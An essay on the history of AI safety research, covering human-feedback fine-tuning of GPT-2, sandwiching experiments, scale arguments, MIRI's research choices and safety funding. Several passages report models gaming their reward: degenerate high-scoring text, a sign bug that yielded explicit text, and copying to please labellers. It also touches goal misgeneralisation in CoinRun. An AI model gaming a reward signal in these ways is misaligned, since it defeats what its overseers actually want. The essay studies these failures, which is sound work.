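By 2019 language models were good enough to study the narrower question of whether people's judgements could change how a model writes. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) took the method that Christiano's team had used on Atari games and applied it to the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Labellers picked the best of four pieces of text, a second network learned from their choices to predict a reward, and GPT-2 was trained to increase that reward.

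A model trained this way can drift into nonsense that happens to score well. When the OpenAI team left out any safeguard, in a test that rewarded cheerful text, the model wrote strings such as "easily easily easily!". They therefore subtracted a penalty:

adjusted reward = predicted reward − β × ln(new model's probability of the text / original model's probability of the text)

With β at 0.1, the value used for news summaries, a summary that the new model is 100 times as likely to write as the original model has its reward reduced by 0.1 × ln 100, or about 0.46. This penalty is substantial because the rewards were scaled to have a standard deviation of 1.

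The method worked for style with little data. After 5,000 comparisons, labellers preferred the new model's continuations to the original's 88 per cent of the time for cheerful text and 86 per cent for vivid description.

The summarisation model was trained on 60,000 comparisons, but it learned to copy, taking whole sentences from the source 71 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 per cent for news articles. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96 per cent of the time for Reddit and 84 per cent for news, but they liked the first three sentences of the article better still. Copying kept the summaries accurate. The team found no false statements in 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries. A version trained on human-written summaries paraphrased more, and only 8 of 30 Reddit summaries and 19 of 30 news summaries had no false statements. Its errors often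 came from swapping names or merging sentences that did not belong together.

The team suspected that some labellers were just checking for copied sentences, a quick way to see that a summary is accurate. Two researchers choosing the best of four texts agreed about 60 per cent of the time. A researcher and a labeller agreed only about 40 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing.

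A coding mistake caused a stranger failure by reversing the sign of both the reward and the penalty. This trained the model to produce the text labellers disliked most, while still writing fluent English. The labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished.

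Ziegler and colleagues blamed the experiment's limits on the quality of their data rather than on GPT-2. Later work supports them. When OpenAI returned to Reddit summaries in 2020 with more careful labelling, people preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61 per cent of the time. That model was smaller than the full GPT-2, though OpenAI had probably trained it on more text.

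A small group could have done part of this work in 2019. A training run for style needed less than ten times the arithmetic of training AlexNet, and OpenAI published some of its labels and the code for the smallest GPT-2. The 60,000 comparisons would have cost more. At two minutes each, they would have taken 2,000 hours, or $14,500 at the US minimum wage.

Even at OpenAI, Ziegler and colleagues thought that language models were unlikely to be ready for debate or similar schemes in their full generality. They pointed to a restricted form that already worked, in which Perez and others (2019) had programs debate by quoting sentences from a text. This helped a question-answering program handle unfamiliar kinds of question. Researchers could therefore test some aspects of debate with text, provided that the debaters only chose sentences and did not write them.

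### Models that know more than their supervisors

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, writing in a personal capacity, argued that models had become strong enough for researchers to practise on a small version of the long-term problem of getting a model to use its knowledge to help people who know less. Her example was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. It had absorbed a great deal about illnesses and remedies, probably enough to give better advice than strangers on Reddit. But it had learned to continue text, so when someone described their symptoms, it might answer like a random internet user.

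Cotra proposed an experiment that she called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task at which the model could outperform one group of people but not another. In medical advice, for example, it could outperform laypeople but not doctors. The laypeople then train the model using whatever tools and methods the researchers can devise, without any help from the doctors. If the result is as good as what the doctors would have produced, the method of supervision works.

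Cotra wanted research on fuzzy tasks, such as giving advice or writing a story, which have no exact score. AlphaGo Zero played Go far better than any person in 2017, but she did not think it suitable because the rules of Go state exactly who has won. Training on that signal brings out all of the program's skill without anyone having to judge its moves. By her account, researchers had no access to models that could outdo people at fuzzy tasks until about 2019, and the field had largely settled on its research plans before then.

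One of her readers objected that she had undervalued toy models, small systems built to show a single phenomenon clearly, and had given little argument for why working at scale would teach more. Another suggested creating the gap in knowledge artificially, by giving capable people too little time or withholding some of the facts. Ought had done much the same with its 650-character limit. A third pointed out that business owners have always had to supervise lawyers whose work they cannot fully judge, and that nobody has found a good general solution.

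The objection about toy models is fair for many questions, as the gridworlds and the study of modular addition showed, but it is weaker for Cotra's own question. A toy model of supervision still needs a task that the machine does well and the supervisor cannot easily check. Before GPT-3, researchers had mostly created such tasks by hiding pixels or pages from the judge, which tests whether she can cope with missing facts but not whether she can follow reasoning that is beyond her.

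Eliezer Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger of MIRI commented on a draft, and Yudkowsky doubted that a perfect scoring rule would make a system safe, because a program trained hard on it could still end up with goals of its own. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin is a mild example. Game-playing programs could therefore be used to study one important safety question, even if they did not suit Cotra's.

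Yudkowsky and Hubinger were both more interested in looking inside the model. Yudkowsky wanted to find where GPT-3 held its medical knowledge and make it use that knowledge, instead of treating the model as a black box and working from outside. Hubinger called understanding the insides of language models the most valuable direction within standard machine-learning research, and he worried that Cotra's plan would turn into product engineering. Yudkowsky still thought well enough of OpenAI's 2020 work on summaries to say that MIRI might fund work as good if nobody else would.

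Before GPT-3, researchers could have started on the work Yudkowsky and Hubinger wanted. The smallest GPT-2 already contained the circuit for picking names, though it had little medical knowledge.

### Which abilities need a large model

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao started EleutherAI in July 2020 as an online group to replicate GPT-3 in the open. In a 2021 defence of the plan, EleutherAI argued that some important safety research is possible only with large pretrained models, because smaller models don't noticeably show certain abilities. Its example was few-shot learning, in which a model learns a task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights.

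OpenAI trained eight versions of GPT-3 and tested their arithmetic by showing each some solved sums before asking for a new one. The version with 13 billion parameters got two-digit additions and subtractions right only about half the time, and the smaller ones did worse. The largest, with 175 billion, got nearly all of them right. Google researchers similarly reported in 2022 that asking a model to write out its reasoning improved its answers only at around 100 billion parameters. Nobody in 2019 could have studied whether such reasoning reflected how a model reached its answers, because writing it out did not yet improve them.

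Some of the suddenness comes from how researchers keep score. Suppose a model has to get five digits right and gets each one right with probability p. Its chance of a fully correct answer is p⁵:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all five right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 95% | 77% |

If a test counts an answer as correct only when every digit is right, steady progress on single digits looks like a leap. Schaeffer and others made this argument in 2023 about many of the abilities that seemed to appear at scale. It suggests that researchers studying how an ability develops can look for its beginnings in a smaller model. However, a smaller model that is right only 3 per cent of the time is still useless to a researcher who needs a debater that gets its facts right.

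In 2021 Elhage and colleagues described a simple kind of learning from the prompt in tiny, two-layer transformers. Some attention heads in these models look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict the word that followed it last time. Researchers could have trained such a model in 2018. Size alone is also a poor guide to what a model can do, as the comparison of GPT-2 with the small Qwen models showed.

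EleutherAI was right about questions that depend on a model being good at something difficult, but its argument is less convincing for interpretability in general. EleutherAI's own Pythia models, released in 2023 for studying how training works, include some smaller than the smallest GPT-2.

The complaint about access was justified, but it applies to the years after 2019. OpenAI did not release GPT-3's weights, and outsiders could use the model only through a paid interface. EleutherAI released GPT-J in 2021 and a model with 20 billion weights in early 2022, both far smaller than GPT-3. For about two years, then, small groups could not examine the internals of a model that was good enough for some of these questions.

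### What a small group could study, and when

In this table, "yes" means that a group with a few thousand dollars and one capable researcher could have run a useful experiment.

| Question | 2015 | 2017 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why do tiny changes fool an image classifier? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What do the neurons in an image classifier detect? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can a person tell an honest expert from a dishonest one? | Yes, with people | Yes, with people | Yes, with people |
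| Do agents exploit a badly written reward? | With difficulty | Yes | Yes |
| Can an agent learn a goal from human comparisons? | With difficulty | Yes | Yes |
| Can human comparisons change how a language model writes? | No | Barely | Yes |
| Can machines debate by choosing pixels or quotations? | Pixels only | Pixels only | Yes |
| Can machines debate freely in English? | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
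| Can people supervise a model that outdoes them at a fuzzy task? | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Is a model's written reasoning honest? | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

Two entries for 2015 are marked "with difficulty" because of the state of the software before Gym. The entries for debate with pixels are generous in another way, because nobody had proposed the idea before 2018.

The questions that researchers could not study with the models of the time were among the most important for advanced AI, and a group could reasonably have decided to work only on them. Its two sensible options would then have been theory and experiments with people, and Ought chose the second. Anyone with a web page and a budget for participants could have studied the question about honest and dishonest experts in 2015, without a GPU, but Ought did not run its first serious experiments until 2019.

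Better models did not quickly settle whether debate makes judges more accurate. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Parrish and others found in 2022 that it did not on questions about short stories, while a 2023 study using the same set of questions found that it did. The 2023 researchers credited longer debates, judges who could ask questions, and a wider gap in knowledge, because their judges could not read the story at all. In 2024, six years after the experiment with digits, the self-play study trained openly available language models to debate in English and found that this made the judge more accurate.

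## What the safety nonprofits chose to do and what they said held them back

By 2017 a small group could have run useful experiments on image classifiers or game-playing agents for a few thousand dollars. The safety nonprofits' research agendas, hiring plans and fundraising appeals are the best evidence of whether they wanted to, and MIRI left the fullest record.

### A computer the size of Jupiter

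MIRI published its first research agenda in 2014, on "agent foundations", the mathematics of a reasoner that is smaller than the world it reasons about and must also reason about itself. One problem was logical uncertainty. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every mathematical truth, so it can't guide a bet on the billionth digit of pi by someone who hasn't computed it. A sensible person would give each of the ten digits a 10 per cent chance. In 2016 MIRI's researchers found a general method for assigning such probabilities, which they called logical induction. The proof needed no GPU, and the method is far too slow for practical use.

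In the 2015 essay *MIRI's Approach*, Nate Soares, then MIRI's director, explained how the institute picked its problems. It looked for problems that nobody could solve even if the challenge were much simpler, for instance with enormous computing power and a very simple goal. His example was a computer the size of Jupiter and the single goal of making as much diamond as possible.

Soares argued that researchers already knew, in principle, how to build a program that maximises a score. With unlimited computing, it could treat every possible program up to some length as a theory of its surroundings, discard the theories that contradict what it has seen, and take the actions that the remaining theories predict will score highest. It could do this without looking inside the theories. But a program meant to maximise the amount of diamond in the world would not receive a score for diamond from its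 surroundings. It would have to find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world, check how they are bonded, and keep counting the same thing after it learned that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. Nobody knew how to write that program, even for a computer with unlimited power.

Soares compared alignment research to chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly given unlimited time, and practical programs took another 46 years to beat the world champion. He thought that someone with Poe's understanding of chess was not ready to write chess programs, and that alignment researchers were in much the same position.

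He also gave a reason for distrusting experiments. In 2002 the researchers Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design a circuit that would produce a regular oscillating signal. One of the winning designs used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio aerial and amplified a signal from a nearby computer instead of generating its own. If the researchers had tested it only in a simulation that left out radio waves, they would not have predicted this.

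A group that chose problems because a Jupiter-sized computer would not solve them had no reason to buy more graphics cards. Unlimited computing may not make the alignment problem simpler, though. A machine that looks much further ahead has to evaluate stranger futures, so its designers may find it harder to say what they want. Neural networks also got very good at Go and image recognition without anyone first working out the theory that Soares thought was missing.

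### The machine-learning programme of 2016

In its first agenda, MIRI took no position on whether advanced AI would resemble neural networks. By May 2016, MIRI thought deep learning had done well enough to justify asking what would follow if advanced AI did resemble them, and it assigned half its researchers to eight problems related to that possibility.

Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues set out the problems in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), and illustrated the first with a well-known parable about an army network trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did suspiciously well because it was judging by brightness, as all the Soviet tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud. The MIRI team wanted a classifier that would detect that it had never seen a Soviet tank on a cloudy day, and ask about it. Other problems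 included how to stop an agent causing large side effects, and how to make it stop once it had more or less achieved its goal instead of pursuing a perfect score.

Several of these problems could be studied with cheap experiments, and people outside MIRI ran them. That same year, Hendrycks and Gimpel tested whether classifiers could flag unfamiliar inputs, and Turner later tested a penalty for side effects. MIRI's own stated goal for the programme, however, was "formal models and theoretical tools" (MIRI, 2016), and that August it was advertising for a type theorist, a specialist in a branch of logic that programmers use to rule out errors.

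Taylor and colleagues chose theory because they wanted guarantees that a system would make no significant mistakes after some initial period. They considered conformal prediction, a technique that gives a set of possible labels that includes the right one about 95 per cent of the time. That still allows about 500 misses in 10,000 decisions, and they were thinking of systems for which one miss could be a catastrophe. No test on 10,000 photographs can establish that a system will never make a serious mistake. They contrasted their approach with the more empirical "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and said the field needed both.

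The programme lasted about a year. MIRI graded its own progress in *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) on a scale from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable). Most of the machine-learning work fell under two headings, error tolerance and value specification. In 2016, Soares had predicted a 3 for each, but they got a 1 and a 2. Logical uncertainty, from the older agenda, got a 5.

Two of the programme's researchers, Jessica Taylor and Patrick LaVictoire, had left by mid-2017. MIRI reported their departure in the same newsletter as a gift of $1.01 million, its largest to that point. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) described the machine-learning problems as "less obviously tractable" than its other work and gave the departures as the main reason that spending in 2017 differed from the plan. MIRI therefore gave up the programme for lack of progress and people, when it had more money than ever.

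### Engineers, but not for neural networks

In April 2017, MIRI's staff thought it moderately more likely than before that someone would build general AI before 2035, partly because AlphaGo had reached superhuman play without any great conceptual advance. MIRI concluded that more of its work should allow for systems like those that already existed, and began looking for software engineers who could quickly build and test safety ideas related to machine learning. This was the closest MIRI's plans came in these years to neural-network experiments.

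MIRI raised $5.85 million in 2017, more than two and a half times its 2016 total and about $3.75 million more than it spent. About 42 per cent of the money, nearly $2.5 million, came from gifts of cryptocurrency, thanks to the same boom that doubled the price of graphics cards. At Amazon's 2017 price, the surplus was enough to rent eight V100s for 17 years.

MIRI planned to spend its money on hiring. By December 2017 it hoped to add around ten researchers over two years, mostly engineers and preferably with machine learning experience, and it judged how much more it could use in donations by how many people it could hire. Hiring was slow, and a summer scheme that trained programmers to be research engineers produced one hire.

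MIRI could afford alternatives to theory in 2018, so what it did then is a good test of whether its preference for theory was real. That November, MIRI (2018) described three new lines of research, all of which involved writing software. The first was a search for an entirely new way of building learning systems, to replace gradient descent, the repeated small adjustment of weights by which neural networks train. The second was a search for forms of machine reasoning that people could read directly. The third was to study some alignment problems through computer experiments that went deeper than existing ones. MIRI wrote that it was "not particularly focused on deep neural networks".

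MIRI's choice of programming language suggests the same thing. Nearly everyone who trained neural networks worked in Python, because that was the main language for using TensorFlow and PyTorch. MIRI's engineers wrote much of their code in Haskell, a language popular with logicians, which checks that a program's parts fit together before it runs. Edward Kmett, a leading Haskell developer, was on the team. According to the November advertisement, applicants did not need a background in machine learning. Soares added that the methods under study would not be classifying pictures of cats any time soon.

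He said he passed over existing networks because he believed an advanced system built on similar principles would be too opaque to align, even if researchers made the existing ones much more reliable. On that view, an experiment showing how to fix a flaw in an image classifier might have been a good result, but it would have concerned a kind of system that researchers could not align once it became advanced.

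MIRI also feared that its own research could speed up AI. Soares hoped its discoveries would be like interval arithmetic, in which a computer carries an upper and a lower limit through every calculation. This makes the answer more trustworthy but doesn't make anything run faster. He worried that they might turn out more like probability theory, which isn't needed to run image classifiers but helped people invent them. MIRI therefore decided to keep most results private unless it had a reason to release them. It expected this to make recruitment and fundraising harder and to reduce outside feedback.

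MIRI did not name hardware as a constraint in its plans of May and August 2016, its strategy of April 2017 or its long update of November 2018. It repeatedly said it lacked suitable people. It wrote that, until its new research began, only an unusual kind of mathematician could speed up its work. Silence about a constraint is usually weak evidence that there was none, but it is stronger here because several of these documents were partly appeals to donors, and a shortage of GPUs is about the easiest need for a donor to meet. Because of MIRI's secrecy, outsiders cannot tell how much computing its engineers used after 2017.

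A general shortage of money did hold MIRI back somewhat. Soares wrote that MIRI had wanted for years to try other approaches when it could afford to, and that recent donations had made this possible. He said funding was still something of a bottleneck, though less than it used to be. With more money, MIRI might well have hired programmers in 2015, who would probably have written Haskell, as its later hires did.

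### Oxford, Berkeley and San Francisco

The other groups wrote much less about what constrained them. FHI (2017) described the problems of a growing organisation in its update for the second quarter of 2017. It had secured 50 per cent more office space and was reorganising its research management and operations team.

University rules governed how FHI could spend its money. In 2019 Sören Mindermann, who was about to start a doctorate in machine learning at Oxford with a desk at FHI, applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that makes mostly small grants for work on large-scale risks, to roughly double his stipend of £15,000 a year. The compromises he listed included cheaper housing, slow journeys, waiting for health care and time spent comparing prices. He did not mention computing, which his department presumably supplied. The fund gave him $36,982. In its *August 2019* report,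 Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, wrote that he thought Oxford's budget rules made it hard for FHI to pay for this kind of personal support itself.

CHAI, at Berkeley, is the clearest case of a group that wanted to run experiments and did. Its best-known early work, from 2016, was mostly mathematics. It modeled a robot and a person as players in a game with a shared goal that only the person knows, and tested the idea on a small grid. Within three years, CHAI's students were training adversaries against simulated wrestlers for a few hundred dollars. The students learned from supervisors and fellow students whom MIRI and Ought could not easily have hired.

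Ought used human participants because it thought language models were too weak. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* report said its grant to Ought was only $50,000 because hiring limited Ought more than funding did. The same round included only $50,000 for MIRI because Habryka judged MIRI's finances to be solid.

### What people asked a small funder for

The Long-Term Future Fund supported students, independent researchers and small charities, the groups one would expect to be short of computing. In three rounds in 2019 it made 49 grants totalling about $1.76 million, and none of the one-line project descriptions mentions hardware.

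One applicant to the Long-Term Future Fund did ask for money for computing. Joar Skalse, an Oxford undergraduate, requested $10,000 to improve his machine learning skills before starting on safety research. In the passage the fund published, he wrote that he needed computing to train large models and run long reinforcement learning experiments. He also wanted to live in Oxford during the vacations and go to conferences.

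Skalse co-wrote "Risks from Learned Optimization", which described a worry closely related to the one the CoinRun experiment later tested. So at least one of the people best placed to try such an experiment in 2019 felt short of computing power. His grant would have paid for about a hundred CoinRun runs. But Habryka recommended it in the hope of more conceptual work like the paper, which he considered the most important type of alignment research.

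Other people who wanted to learn machine learning mostly asked for time. Orpheus Lummis got $10,000 to work through textbooks and program well-known reinforcement learning algorithms from scratch before a doctorate. Alex Turner got $30,000 to spend less of his doctorate teaching and more of it on work that included two of the problems in MIRI's abandoned programme. Habryka (2019) reported a November grant of $10,000 to Joe Collman, who planned to study debate and machine learning under David Krueger's guidance.

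Theory did well by comparison. In the three rounds, seven grants totaling $200,000 went to individuals for independent work on the foundations of agency and similar conceptual questions. This partly reflected the fund managers' beliefs. Habryka wrote in the April report that newcomers on an academic path might go straight into research that makes AI more capable, which he generally thought harmful even when the researcher cared about safety, though he was somewhat unsure of this. A student who read the report could reasonably have concluded that a proposal about category theory was more likely to be funded than one about training networks.

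Mentors were scarce too. The fund gave $95,000 over the three rounds to AI Safety Camp, where most of the CoinRun team later met. The camp's organisers wrote that established researchers had too little time to supervise newcomers. Habryka's main worry about the camps was that participants got too little feedback.

The published reports leave out nearly everyone the fund turned down, so someone who asked for $50,000 of GPU time and got nothing would probably not appear in them. Others may not have applied for computing because they thought the fund did not pay for it.

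### Krueger's route, and his shortage of GPUs

Krueger got into deep learning without the help of any safety organisation. He had studied at Reed College, which had no computer science department at the time, and in late 2012 he was choosing among seven subjects for graduate school. He picked Geoffrey Hinton's course on neural networks from about a dozen free online courses. In one afternoon he went from thinking human-level AI was probably a century away to thinking it might be a couple of decades away, and he decided to join a deep learning group.

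The University of Montreal surprised him by admitting him in 2013. He considered it about the best place in the world for the subject. He was still learning basic programming when he arrived. The laboratory had the machines, the people who wrote Theano, and colleagues who could explain why a network was not learning.

Krueger's difficulties in the lab were social. Over drinks, a labmate asked what would happen after someone built superhuman AI, and Krueger answered that it would eat the earth. The others looked at him as if he were mad. After Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, Krueger argued the point with Yoshua Bengio, one of his supervisors, in a 66-reply thread on the group's mailing list. Bengio thought then that people worried because they had read too much science fiction, though he later became a prominent advocate of reducing the risk.

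A person who took AI risk seriously could therefore get access to the best hardware and teachers then available by taking a free course and applying successfully. One case doesn't show how many others could have done the same, and Krueger may have been lucky in his timing, since the field soon became much more competitive. Still, hardly anyone in safety circles seems to have tried in 2013, and Krueger names only one predecessor, Owain Evans.

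Eight years later Krueger was running his own laboratory at Cambridge and was short of computing power. The group had fewer than two GPUs per member, none of them up to date, according to *David Krueger*, a grant record from the AI Risk Mitigation Fund. In February 2021 the team that ran the Long-Term Future Fund gave him $200,000 for hardware, as much as it had given the seven theorists in 2019. The fund credits the grant with supporting several influential papers, though a funder is not a neutral judge of its own grants.

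The best direct evidence that a shortage of GPUs limited safety research concerns Krueger's group and dates from after 2019. The group's members trained neural networks for a living, so two of them could easily need the same machine on the same day. MIRI never had that problem because hardly anyone there needed one. Models had also grown, so a GPU with ample memory for an Atari agent in 2016 was limiting for the language models of 2021.

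### OpenAI's turn to outside capital

OpenAI's finances are the strongest evidence that computing was expensive for a nonprofit. In 2017, when it was still purely a charity, it spent $7.9 million on cloud computing, about a quarter of its budget and nearly four times MIRI's total spending. When it set up its for-profit arm in March 2019, it said it would have to invest billions of dollars over the following years in computing, staff and supercomputers. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that July.

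By OpenAI's account, its leaders concluded in early 2017 that general AI would take vast amounts of computing. They did not expect donors to pay for it, since OpenAI had raised under $45 million from Elon Musk, one of its founders, and a little over $90 million from everyone else. When Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, it responded by publishing some of his old e-mails. In one from December 2018, he wrote that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough to keep up with Google, and that OpenAI needed billions a year. OpenAI chose which e-mails to publish and wanted to win the lawsuit, but Musk was making the same argument in private at the time, and the company's later spending supports it.

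OpenAI needed the money to build the most capable systems in the world, and an organisation that hopes to make advanced AI safe by building it first needs billions of dollars. Safety experiments cost far less, as the $25 Atari runs with human feedback had shown. Finding out why agents misbehave takes a few thousand dollars and somebody who can program the agents.

OpenAI's safety researchers benefited from the larger budget. They worked next to the people who had trained GPT-2 and written the standard reinforcement learning code, and they never had to ration their runs the way Matthew Rahtz did. A charity would have had to spend many millions to provide the same conditions, and hiring one good engineer would have been a cheaper start.

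### What AI researchers say they lack

Surveys offer a check on these few cases. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey that asked AI researchers in the United States what limited their work. The Georgetown team compiled a list of about 27,000 people who had published in leading conferences and journals and 3,900 people in industry. In 2022 it received 410 complete responses, two-thirds of them from academics, and 123 partial ones.

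Respondents each picked the project from the past five years that had contributed most to their field, and rated how important various factors had been to its success. Ninety per cent rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important, compared with 52 per cent for large amounts of computing and 51 per cent for unique data. If their budget doubled, about half would first hire researchers or engineers, and about a fifth would first buy more or better computing.

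Still, 76 per cent of respondents had at least sometimes revised a project in the previous two years because they lacked computing power, although 43 per cent had never rejected one for that reason. On average, respondents turned down or abandoned projects more often because they lacked data or researchers than because they lacked computing power. Academics reported spending less money than people in industry but using a similar number of GPU-hours. The heaviest users worried most about running short of computing power, which fits Krueger's laboratory well.

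The survey is weaker evidence about the safety groups of the 2010s. It was done three years after the period, in one country, and fewer than 2 per cent of the people on the list answered. More seriously, everyone who answered was already working in AI. A mathematician who had given up on neural networks in 2014 because she couldn't afford a GPU would not have been on the list. The main question was also about successful projects, which by definition had enough computing.

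People also adapt to the resources they have. One respondent told Gelles and colleagues about "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things", and said such projects could fill several lifetimes. This is probably both good news about research that needs few resources and a sign that scarcity shapes what people want to study.

In a smaller survey in 2024, Apoorv Khandelwal and others at Brown University asked 50 academics at 35 institutions about their computing, and two-thirds rated their satisfaction at 3 or less out of 5. By then the interesting models were thousands of times larger than those of 2016, so these ratings are weak evidence of whether a safety charity in 2016 was short of GPUs.

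### Was MIRI's choice a mistake?

Critics say that MIRI bet heavily against deep learning and lost. People at MIRI have conceded this in two senses. Before the breakthroughs, Yudkowsky did not expect neural networks to be the method that mastered Go. Later, MIRI judged that nobody could align systems built on deep learning in time, so it looked for an approach to AI that would be easier to align. It thought this would probably fail but was worth trying.

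MIRI concentrated on the engineering work until about 2020, and as far as outsiders can tell, that work failed. Yudkowsky and Soares came to regard their past alignment research as unsuccessful, and MIRI now focuses mainly on policy and communications. The two remained just as pessimistic about aligning deep networks, so in their view the failure does not show that they should have studied those networks.

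The best argument for MIRI's choice is that almost nobody else, even among people worried about AI, would have done its work on agent foundations, whereas thousands of researchers were already studying neural networks. The reviewer Larks, in the *2018 AI Safety Literature Review*, called even MIRI's limited turn to machine learning in 2016 a mistake. Some who thought MIRI's approach was unlikely to work also agreed that at least one team should try it, in case the enthusiasts for deep learning were wrong.

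That argument is stronger for 2014 than for 2018. By 2018, neural networks had beaten the world's best Go players, and MIRI thought advanced AI was more likely to resemble neural networks than it had previously believed. Very few of the thousands of people who trained networks were asking what would happen if a system much more capable than its makers pursued the wrong goal. MIRI had thought about little else for over a decade and could have brought them good questions, as the CoinRun experiment later showed.

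MIRI's case against deep learning also rested on a claim it could have begun to test. Soares thought neural networks were too opaque to align, but Chris Olah's team later managed to read some of the circuits in an old image classifier. A first look would have taken MIRI a gaming graphics card and a year of one person's time. Reading some circuits is far from understanding a whole network, let alone a dangerous one, and Soares might have looked at the same circuits and stayed just as worried.
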